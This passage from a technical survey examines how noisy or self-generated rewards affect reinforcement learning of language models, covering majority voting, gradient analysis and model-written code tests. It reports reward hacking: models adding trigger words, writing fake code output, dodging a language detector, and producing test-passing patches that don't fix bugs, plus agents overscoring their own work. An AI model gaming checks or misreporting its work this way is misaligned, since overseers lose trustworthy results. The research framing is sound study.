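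Other methods change how much weight each vote receives. Co-Reward (also called Co-rewarding) takes a second vote on a reworded version of the question and rewards agreement with each vote. A mistake caused by the original wording may then lose one of the votes, but a misconception that survives rewording wins both. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes several more methods. RESTRAIN penalises answers given with low confidence, and SPINE trains only on tokens where the model is choosing between several continuations. The paper's own method treats an answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers.

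Wang and colleagues make training more cautious on questions where the vote is divided and store earlier material to limit forgetting. Across six tests and five models, their method matched or beat the strongest competing form of test-time reinforcement learning in 24 of 30 cases. The method reduces the damage from accidental majorities. But an answer that wins 60 of 64 votes looks equally reliable whether it is right or wrong, and Wang and colleagues say that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

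He and colleagues had more lasting success when they replaced agreement with an explicit check by the model itself. The task was Countdown, in which the model writes an expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. The model then checked whether the expression used the right numbers and gave the right total. They call this an external reward because arithmetic determines whether an answer is correct, but the model still did the checking during training, so it is not an outside check in the sense used here. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 as the model found answers that its own check wrongly accepted, then recovered, while the true reward kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

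## When wrong labels cancel out and when they add up

Majority voting can produce mostly correct rewards even when most of its labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zuo and colleagues began their test-time training, 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

### Right rewards from a wrong label

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question whose correct answer is 60. It gives 72 twice, 60 once, and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 72, so the label is wrong. Both 72s receive a reward they shouldn't, and the 60 misses one it should have had. The other seven answers match neither 60 nor 72, so they correctly receive nothing, and seven of the ten rewards are right despite the wrong label.

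According to *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), every reward is right when the vote is right. When the vote is wrong, the only samples with wrong rewards are those with the leading answer or the right one. If all questions count equally, the overall figure of 92% means that about 87% of the rewards were right on questions with wrong labels. The leading answer and the right answer therefore made up only about 13% of the samples on those questions, and the rest were scattered across other wrong answers. *TR-ICRL* (2026), a method that gives a model its rewards as messages in the prompt, reports the same effect under the name "lucky reward". On AIME 2024, only 16.6% of its labels were right, but 71.7% of its rewards were.

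High reward accuracy doesn't explain why training works, though. A grader that rejected all ten answers would be right nine times out of ten and give the model nothing to learn from. Under GRPO, each 72 in the example has an advantage of +2.0, and the 60 has −0.5, the same as the seven scattered answers, so on this question the vote trains the model towards 72 and away from 60.

### Adding up errors over a batch

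Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the success by looking at the whole batch. Each question produces a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change every weight. The training program adds the gradients from all the questions in a batch and makes one update. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the gradients from the other questions caused the rest.

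The rest of the batch can therefore outweigh the effect of a wrong label. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions Wilson and colleagues analysed. They estimate that the update from voting still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those 76.

Wrong labels are dangerous when the errors on different questions push the weights the same way, because their combined effect then eventually grows in proportion to their number, as the useful part of the gradients does. Errors in unrelated directions add up like the steps of a random walk, so four times as many errors push the weights only twice as far.

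Wilson and colleagues measure the result as misdirection, $R$. This is the size of the part of the voting update that points away from the answer-key update, divided by the size of the answer-key update:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

$B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share with wrong labels. $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of an error and a correct gradient. $\rho_e$ is the coherence of the errors, meaning the average alignment between pairs of them, and $\rho_g$ is the same for correct gradients. Coherence is zero when the errors or gradients share no direction.

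Suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and correct gradients are equally large, and the correct gradients have a coherence of 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, errors share no direction | Misdirection, error coherence 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2,560 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A larger batch removes the misdirection in the middle column, but it cannot bring the misdirection in the last column below 0.50. At 256 questions, a batch with 90% wrong labels and no shared direction would have a misdirection of 0.38, which is lower than that of a batch with 50% wrong labels and a coherence of 0.02. Wrong labels can also shrink the useful part of the update, which slows learning without changing its direction. This formula leaves out that effect.

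### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates using the cosine, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Two answer-key updates from different questions have a cosine far below 1, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. The cosine between voting and answer-key updates should therefore be judged against the cosine between two answer-key updates, rather than against 1. The last column estimates the cosine between voting and answer-key updates for a very large batch, with a 95% interval. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

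| Model | Key against key | Voting against key | Estimate for a very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The agreement is close, but the Llama intervals are wide. A cosine of 0.92 would still mean an angle of about 23 degrees. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from voting had a coherence of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. The correct gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on questions where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong.

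These comparisons leave out questions on which the key gives every sample the same reward, since the key then produces no gradient to compare with. This removed 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. The model always gets some of these questions wrong, and a vote can still reward a wrong answer on them. Including all 256 raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, although the estimate for a very large batch stayed near 1, at 0.985.

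Wilson and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of errors matters when their number stays about the same. They took the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some at random. In a second version, they flipped about as many by a rule, rejecting the longest right answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between each resulting update and the correct one.

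| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the length rule turns the update slightly away from the right direction, while random flips leave it intact. The rule favours short answers on every question, so its errors add up. Coherence alone doesn't rank all rewards, because the size of the errors also matters, as the formula implies. A learned reward model had errors at least as coherent as the length rule's, but its estimated cosine was 0.98.

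### Similar steps, different results

Batch effects help explain how a model can become better than its own initial vote. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own votes and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. Before training, the vote was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. These corrections must have come from training on other problems.

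Training with the key still gave a better model. On MATH-500, 20 steps with either reward raised single-try accuracy by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. But majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, and to 84.5% with the key. In an earlier comparison, at step 10, doubling the batch did not close the gap, so something other than misdirection within a single step must cause it.

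Errors may build up between steps. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for correct gradients, and they accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would. Wilson and colleagues therefore call the equivalence "local", meaning that it holds for single updates but not for whole runs. Their runs lasted 26 steps, while voting runs on large problem sets can collapse after hundreds. Errors from a growing tendency to give one answer to every question, as in Ding's model, would share a direction across steps.

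### Noise, confidence and over-reward

Tan and colleagues tested whole training runs with three measures. Write $r_i$ for the reward that answer $i$ receives, $r_i^*$ for its true reward, and $\tilde r_i$ for the reward the model's own answers alone would give it. With $G$ answers to a question,

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i-r_i^*| \qquad\qquad \text{coupling} = 1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i-\tilde r_i|$$

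Noise is the average error in the reward. Coupling is 1 when the reward simply follows the model's own judgment, as in ordinary majority voting. Skew compares under-reward (the reward that right answers fail to get) with over-reward (the undue reward given to wrong answers). If a model is right 40% of the time and errors affect all answers equally, the expected ratio of under-reward to over-reward is 2 to 3. A lower ratio means that the errors tend towards over-reward.

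To vary these separately, Tan and colleagues corrupted correct rewards for synthetic arithmetic problems in controlled ways and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with them. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. With noise held constant, over-reward did more damage than under-reward. Over-reward trains the model towards wrong answers, while under-reward weakens its training towards right ones. Coupling helped on questions where the majority was right and strengthened the error where the majority was wrong. In the self-rewarding methods they tested, noise grew during training and shifted towards over-reward.

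Their remedy is an ensemble of two copies of the model, trained on different parts of the question set so that they develop different habits. Each copy writes eight answers to a question, and the method takes a vote over all sixteen. When support for the leading answer is weak, the method gives partial rewards in proportion to each answer's share of the vote. It also adjusts how many answers of each kind it trains on. At the end, it merges the two copies into one model.

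The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the DAPO mathematics problems and averaged over six benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Single-try accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Each answer's share of the vote | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
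| Two-copy ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

On a single try, the ensemble scored within 1.4 points of training with the answer key, and its accuracy rose smoothly as Tan and colleagues increased the training set from 8,000 samples to about a million. But every method without a key, including the ensemble, ended with a lower pass@8 than it started with.

A more accurate reward can train a worse model. Tan and colleagues prove that vote shares contain less error than all-or-nothing votes when the vote is wrong and the right answer comes second, yet vote shares produced a worse model. The ensemble also lacks an outside check, because both copies are in training and can share a misconception.

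### J, a measure for random errors

For a grader that accepts or rejects answers, a single number predicts the effect of random errors:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

A grader that accepts 50% of wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects 20% of right ones (its false-negative rate) has a $J$ of 0.3. $J$ equals $a-b$ in the formula for the generation-verification gap, so a grader that helps filtering has a positive $J$.

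*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how GRPO behaves with such a grader. The average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, right answers become more common and accuracy eventually approaches 100%, so errors would affect only the speed of learning. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. In the paper's experiments on writing Python code, the direction of learning changed at $J = 0$, as predicted.

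However, real training stops long before it reaches the eventual outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that models in those experiments scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a $J$ of 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The difference between the two noisy scores is small, but it is consistent with Tan and colleagues' claim that over-reward does more harm than under-reward.

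The theory treats each question separately, so it underestimates how well voting works. When the majority is wrong, voting marks every right answer as wrong, so $J$ is negative on that question and the model should get worse there. A more extreme experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey reversed all the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The questions with correct rewards outweighed those with reversed rewards, as the batch account predicts.

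Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared patterns of error in test results on programming problems. Flipping the results for the whole group of answers on 10% of questions lowered Qwen3-8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while flipping the results for 10% of individual answers lowered it to 0.864. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average. Flipping a whole group reverses its advantages, which correct groups can cancel out, but scattered flips also distort the average. Most settings had only one or two runs, and even at 20% whole-group noise, which had several, a loss of almost three points remained possible. The errors also changed every time the model returned to a question, unlike the gaps in a fixed set of tests.

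### Errors a model can learn to trigger

$J$ works as a summary only if errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Random errors meet this condition because every right answer is equally likely to be rejected. Systematic errors also depend on some other feature, such as format, length or a particular word. If the model can produce a feature that gets wrong answers rewarded, it can learn to produce it more often, and the false-positive rate rises during training.

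In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors of each kind into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors mainly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its solutions with that word and accuracy levelled off. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

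The results differed because a correct solution can easily follow "Certainly", but on this task the imitation code replaced the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found that a common trigger does the most harm when answers containing it tend to be wrong. If a trigger that tends to appear in wrong answers is rare at the start, it may disappear before the model learns to use it.

A checker with a lower initial error rate can give a worse result. When one checker accepted wrong answers within a set distance above or below the correct total, accuracy reached a plateau. A version that accepted errors on only one side made fewer mistakes at first but did more damage, probably because it trained the model to overestimate or underestimate.

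A model can also learn to avoid false negatives. Egashira and colleagues made a checker reject correct answers written in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo, another open model, added repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic after a delay.

Gupta and Joshi gathered results like these from 58 studies. The table gives four controlled comparisons.

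| Error | Effect on the model | Clean result | Result with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Slight loss | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Systematic, the model's own wrong answers used as the key | Loss grows with the error rate | – | 1.5 to 9.8 points lower |
| Learnable, "Certainly" accepted | Plateau | 85.6% | 64.3% |
| Learnable, "python" accepted | Collapse | 85.6% | 0.6% |

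Learnable errors also occur in ordinary graders. With one language-model judge that approved stock openings, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

When a model trains on majority-vote labels, the wrong labels are at first specific to each question and largely cancel. They can later start to add up, because the vote accepts any answer on which all samples agree, and the model can learn to produce agreement without solving anything. Measuring the errors at the start would not reveal that risk.

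### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

If rewards are unrelated to the answers, $J$ is zero and a model should not improve. Yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025 and that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. These results have three competing explanations.

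*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports the contamination explanation, which is that the test questions were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced part of the effect in Qwen2.5 to middle layers that trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions.

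Another explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update, may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against this. It finds that clipping provides no useful learning signal, and that stronger models gain more from random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. The paper also argues against contamination as an explanation, on the evidence that a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs improved with random rewards. But it reports contamination in both that Llama's base model and its teacher, so the experiment cannot show that random rewards work without contamination.

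The newest evidence favours prior ability, meaning skills the model has but uses unreliably. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive versions of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. A very early version learned almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. For the version from the end of general pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. For a version from shortly afterwards, when pretraining had moved to more selective, task-focused data, random rewards added 26.8 points.

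Mao and colleagues also trained two of these versions on the same two sets of answers, with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The accuracy of the answers could not explain the difference, because both versions trained on the same ones. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

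These results show that memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, but the gains are unreliable. Four of the eight runs produced most of the average gain of 26.8 points. Across twelve versions from the later stage of pretraining, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. Identifying a successful run also requires an answer key. Mao and colleagues accept that the models may only have learned to express their existing knowledge more reliably.

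A self-rewarding loop is therefore worth comparing with a control run that uses random rewards. If the control improves as much as the loop, the loop's improvement isn't evidence that the votes carried useful information. The control matters most for Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used. An effect specific to Qwen can't explain all the gains that Zuo and colleagues found with voting, since their Llama models also improved.

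### Which findings conflict

Some findings seem to conflict because the studies tested different kinds of errors or measured different outcomes. Plesner and colleagues concluded that an imperfect grader is good enough, while another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey called noisy data destructive. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors throughout training, whereas the other study used fixed wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that noise lowers the final accuracy of whole runs, while Wilson and colleagues found that random flips don't change the direction of a single update. Both can be true, because updates in the right direction can still be too small or erratic for a limited run to reach the accuracy it would have reached without noise.

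Fixed labels may slow learning and still be safer in a long run, which would also reconcile the conflicting advice about them. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, taken from the untrained model's votes, delivered 63% of the useful part of the update at step 20, compared with 98% for votes from the current model, although the two sets of labels were almost equally accurate. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels made training more stable.

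$J$ predicts that a model should keep learning when 30% of the rewards are reversed. Qwen2.5-7B kept learning even at 40%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Nobody has a tested explanation for the difference.

The other concerns how often to repeat questions. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model returns to the same questions, so they recommend fresh and varied ones. But in long voting runs, He and colleagues found that repeating a small set of problems was safer than training on thousands of mostly new ones. Measuring the coherence of errors over hundreds of steps, on both small and large problem sets, could settle this, but the measurements so far stop at step 20.

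## Using tests the model wrote to check its code

For code, a self-improvement loop can reward programs that pass tests written by the model, instead of relying on agreement or confidence. Each test gives an input and the output a correct program should return. Running the program shows what it actually returns, but the expected output is still a prediction by the model being trained.

Executing the tests is valuable in itself. When Plesner and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model predict the results of existing tests instead of executing them, Qwen3-8B's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. With a 30-billion-parameter model making the predictions, it was 0.871. The two lower scores each come from a single run.

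### The same misreading in program and test

Suppose a model misreads 30% of the specifications it receives. For example, when asked to count the working days from one date to another, including both dates, it leaves out the last day and counts four from Monday to Friday instead of five. Suppose also that each specification can be misread in only one way. The table compares two cases. In the first, the model reads the specification independently for the program and the test. In the second, whenever it misreads the specification, it makes the same mistake in both.

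| Program | Test | Result | Separate misreadings | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Program passes | 49% | 70% |
| Right | Wrong | Program fails | 21% | 0% |
| Wrong | Right | Program fails | 21% | 0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Program passes | 9% | 30% |

If misreadings of the task occur independently in the code and the test, 58% of programs pass, and about one in six of those is wrong. If the test repeats any misreading in the code, every program passes, including the 30% that are wrong.

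The shared misreading does more damage when the model writes several programs for one specification. If seven of eight programs leave out the last day, a test with the same mistake accepts those seven and rejects the only correct one. GRPO then gives the correct program an advantage of −2.65.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code often copied its faults and detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently of the code. Having the model write its tests first, from the specification alone, avoids this copying, though the model can still misread the specification both when it writes the tests and when it writes the code.

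When a model writes tests for its own code, most of the score inflation seems to come from the expected outputs it writes. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when models chose only the test inputs and a known-correct solution supplied the outputs, programs scored up to 5% higher than on the official tests. When the models wrote the outputs too, the inflation reached 40%, and some programs passed even though the model had failed the problem entirely. The models' tests still caught some of their errors.

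### Training on a weak suite

A weak test suite accepts incorrect programs because it leaves out cases. A suite can also contain wrong tests, which reject correct programs because they require something the specification doesn't. Both faults can occur in tests written by people, which have been studied more than tests written by models.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of weak test suites in a preregistered experiment, whose main analysis was fixed before the data existed. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extension with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems with GRPO, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with only the extra tests.

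The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter suite. The models trained on the stricter suite scored only 0.20 points higher on 292 problems outside the training set, which were graded with extra tests. The 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. The differences for two other small models were also within the margin.

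About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded were false positives, meaning they failed the extra tests. They did little harm partly because right and wrong programs that pass in the same group get the same advantage, so training does not favor the wrong ones. All the passing programs were false positives in only about 12% of the groups with a passing program. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of false positives did not grow during training. It also did not grow in runs twice as long with the other two models, although for one of them a moderate rise could have gone undetected.

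This experiment examines consistent errors, which studies of random noise do not, because a fixed test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. But it covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems. A more capable model on longer tasks has more opportunities to find a trick that passes the tests, which would make the error learnable.

The stricter tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them in the main experiment and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. Counting every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the apparent number of errors.

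### Tests that reject correct fixes

Wrong tests are common in collections of coding tasks built from real software. SWE-Gym takes its tasks from GitHub. Each task pairs a bug report, called an issue, with the tests that developers added when they fixed the bug. The model sees the issue but not the tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two families of models compare every requirement in the tests with the issue. They counted a test as wrong only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue.

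By that standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. One task was to add a warning for users who passed data in an outdated way, but the hidden test accepted only the developers' exact wording. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators had earlier reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, another GitHub collection, and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests.

Dropping the tasks that the model never solves does little to reduce the effect of these faulty tasks on training. A never-solved task gives every attempt the same reward, so the model learns almost nothing from it. In a sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had such a test, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. The faulty tasks that it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups from which it learned.

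Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited ones of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Dropping the never-solved tasks produced no such gain.

The same suites were also weak, and 26.1% of the distinct passing fixes in the audited set were wrong. Adding tests to catch these errors made no detectable difference to the trained model, but the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong fixes, and the benchmarks used for scoring can also accept wrong fixes. Arctic-SWE, a concurrent study that the paper cites, reported a gain from stronger tests, but from single runs.

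### What an attacker finds, and how repairs go wrong

Another way to measure a test suite's weakness is to attack it deliberately. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches, or code changes, that pass the tests without fixing the bug. The patches were for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that annotators had approved. Rajan ran every passing patch beside the reference fix and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

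The audit found a hackability rate of 22.4%, down from 28.6% in its first version, which had counted the correct fix as a wrong patch on three tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as attacker, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Some of the patches that differ from the correct fix may also be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rate to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one.

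Ordinary training data contains fewer wrong fixes than these attacks suggest. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from the training data for a public coding agent. A model review classed 6.9% of them as wrong. One patch detected the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table.

Rajan also had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. The faults included a wrong import path and a test that reversed a function's documented behaviour. After these tests were discarded, a model acting as judge reported that many of the remaining tests blocked the wrong patch. Rajan could settle 42 of these verdicts by running the tests, and 16 were wrong because both the reference fix and the wrong patch passed.

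### Training the test writer

If one model writes both programs and tests, and a test is rewarded whenever programs pass it, the easiest way to get the reward is to write trivial tests. Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls this "permissiveness collapse". *Code-A1* (2026) uses two models with opposing goals, one writing programs and the other writing tests to make them fail. This removes the incentive for trivial tests but creates one for incorrect tests, since even a correct program fails a test that expects an impossible output. The test writer therefore needs some way to identify incorrect programs.

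*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that uses labelled tests, which come with the training problems, to score the tests a model writes. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. Programs that pass all the labelled tests count as right. A generated test that accepts every right program earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A generated test that rejects even one right program loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.

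Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts all six and rejects seven of the ten wrong ones scores 7. A test that accepts everything scores 0. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts four wrong ones scores −4.

The scoring rule comes from an analysis of choosing the program that passes the most tests. Let $p_u$ be the share of generated tests that are right, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If right programs pass every right test and fail every wrong one, adding more independent tests makes the choice more reliable only when

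$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

Weak tests raise $p_{01}$, the rate at which wrong programs pass correct tests, and mistakes shared by programs and tests raise $p_{00}$, the rate at which wrong programs pass wrong tests. After training with CURE, $p_{01}$ was 36.5% and $p_{00}$ was 9.1%. At those rates, $\mu$ is positive even if only 13% of the tests are right, because wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. If shared misreadings raised $p_{00}$ to 60%, about half the tests would have to be right for $\mu$ to be positive. If fewer were right, adding tests would make choosing a wrong program more likely.

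CURE trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,500 problems. On average, the accuracy of their tests rose by 37.8 points and the accuracy of their programs by 5.3. When the models' own tests were used to choose among 16 programs, accuracy rose by 9.0 points.

Wang and colleagues then used tests written by a 4-billion-parameter CURE model as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The gains were comparable to those from labelled tests. This is limited evidence for self-supervision because the test writer had learned from labelled tests and was a much better programmer than the model it supervised. It solved 74.6% of the problems on one benchmark, compared with 36.4% for the supervised model.

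Another method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), checks tests against known-correct programs. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model to write programs and tests for problems that come with a reference solution. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a test if the reference solution passes it. Once the reference solution passes about 75% of the tests, the second stage begins, and a test must also make a particular wrong program fail. Starting with the second stage would give a weak model almost no reward to learn from. Rewards for the model's programs come only from the tests supplied with the problems.

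Before training, the smaller of two models gained almost nothing from using its own tests on TACO, a set of competition problems. It solved 5.6% on a single try and 5.8% when it used its tests to choose among 16 programs. After training, those figures were 12.3% and 20.5%. On a second benchmark, however, the model's tests raised accuracy from 14.4% to 22.0% even before training.

*CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains only a test writer, which is rewarded more when a known-correct program passes its test and the test exercises more of that program's branches. *ZeroCoder* (2026) uses no known-correct programs or tests. Its rewards come from running the model's programs against the model's tests.

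| System | What rewards a program | What rewards a test | Known-correct material |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Labelled tests | Accepting right programs and rejecting wrong ones | Labelled tests |
| CURE's test writer training another model | Generated tests | No further training | Labelled tests, when the test writer was trained |
| TCS | Labelled tests | Agreeing with the reference solution, later also rejecting a wrong program | Labelled tests and reference solutions |
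| CVeDRL | No programs trained | Agreeing with a correct program and covering its branches | Correct programs |
| ZeroCoder | Generated tests | Results on generated programs | None |

When a program and a test share a misreading, the program passes just as a correct program passes a correct test, so ZeroCoder's results table alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents kept giving their own work near-perfect scores while their performance on sealed tests stayed low or fell. Keeping an external check to decide which changes to accept improved results for all six models. Nunez's method, CoVer, likewise bases the reward for tests on known correctness, and it raised single-try accuracy by 5.8 and 7.1 points for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

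### The same two faults in mathematics

Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the answers such programs accepted were right, but they accepted only 86–93% of the right answers in mathematics and 35–58% in general science. How many right answers they reject depends heavily on their settings. Four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. One matcher also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more.

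Most of the errors are rejections, so only rejected answers need a second check. In another surveyed study, having a small model recheck them raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Letting a model judge every answer is riskier. On MATH-500, one model judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule-based matcher produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives.

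A written proof has no final answer to match, so a model grader has to follow the argument, and even the best model in *AdvancedMathBench* did this unreliably. Lean checks the argument reliably, but a mistranslated problem can still get through. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A model that overlooks this when translating a problem about differences may prove a statement that is true in Lean but irrelevant to the original problem. Like a test suite, a formal statement can be too weak, so that proving it establishes little, or wrong, so that no proof exists. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including faults of both kinds. In another study, a system translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, but only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

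### Auditing a suite before training

These audits suggest a procedure that an engineer can carry out before spending money on training:

1. Run the reference solution on every test, and for bug fixes, run the original faulty code as well. The reference must pass and the faulty code must fail. This check takes only computing time and would have removed 65 of the 105 model-written tests in Rajan's audit.
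2. Sample 16 programs per task from the model that is about to be trained. If a stricter suite exists, record the share of passing programs that fail it. In the MBPP experiment, this share predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The 18 worst of 250 suites accounted for about half of the false positives, so repairs can start there. A clean result from a few programs means little: if only four pass and none of them fails the stricter suite, the true share could still be 60%.
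3. Look for wrong tests in every task, including those the model sometimes solves. Have a model compare each requirement with the task description, then write a different valid solution and run the tests on it. In the SWE-Gym audit, reading alone agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT, so it can serve as a first pass.
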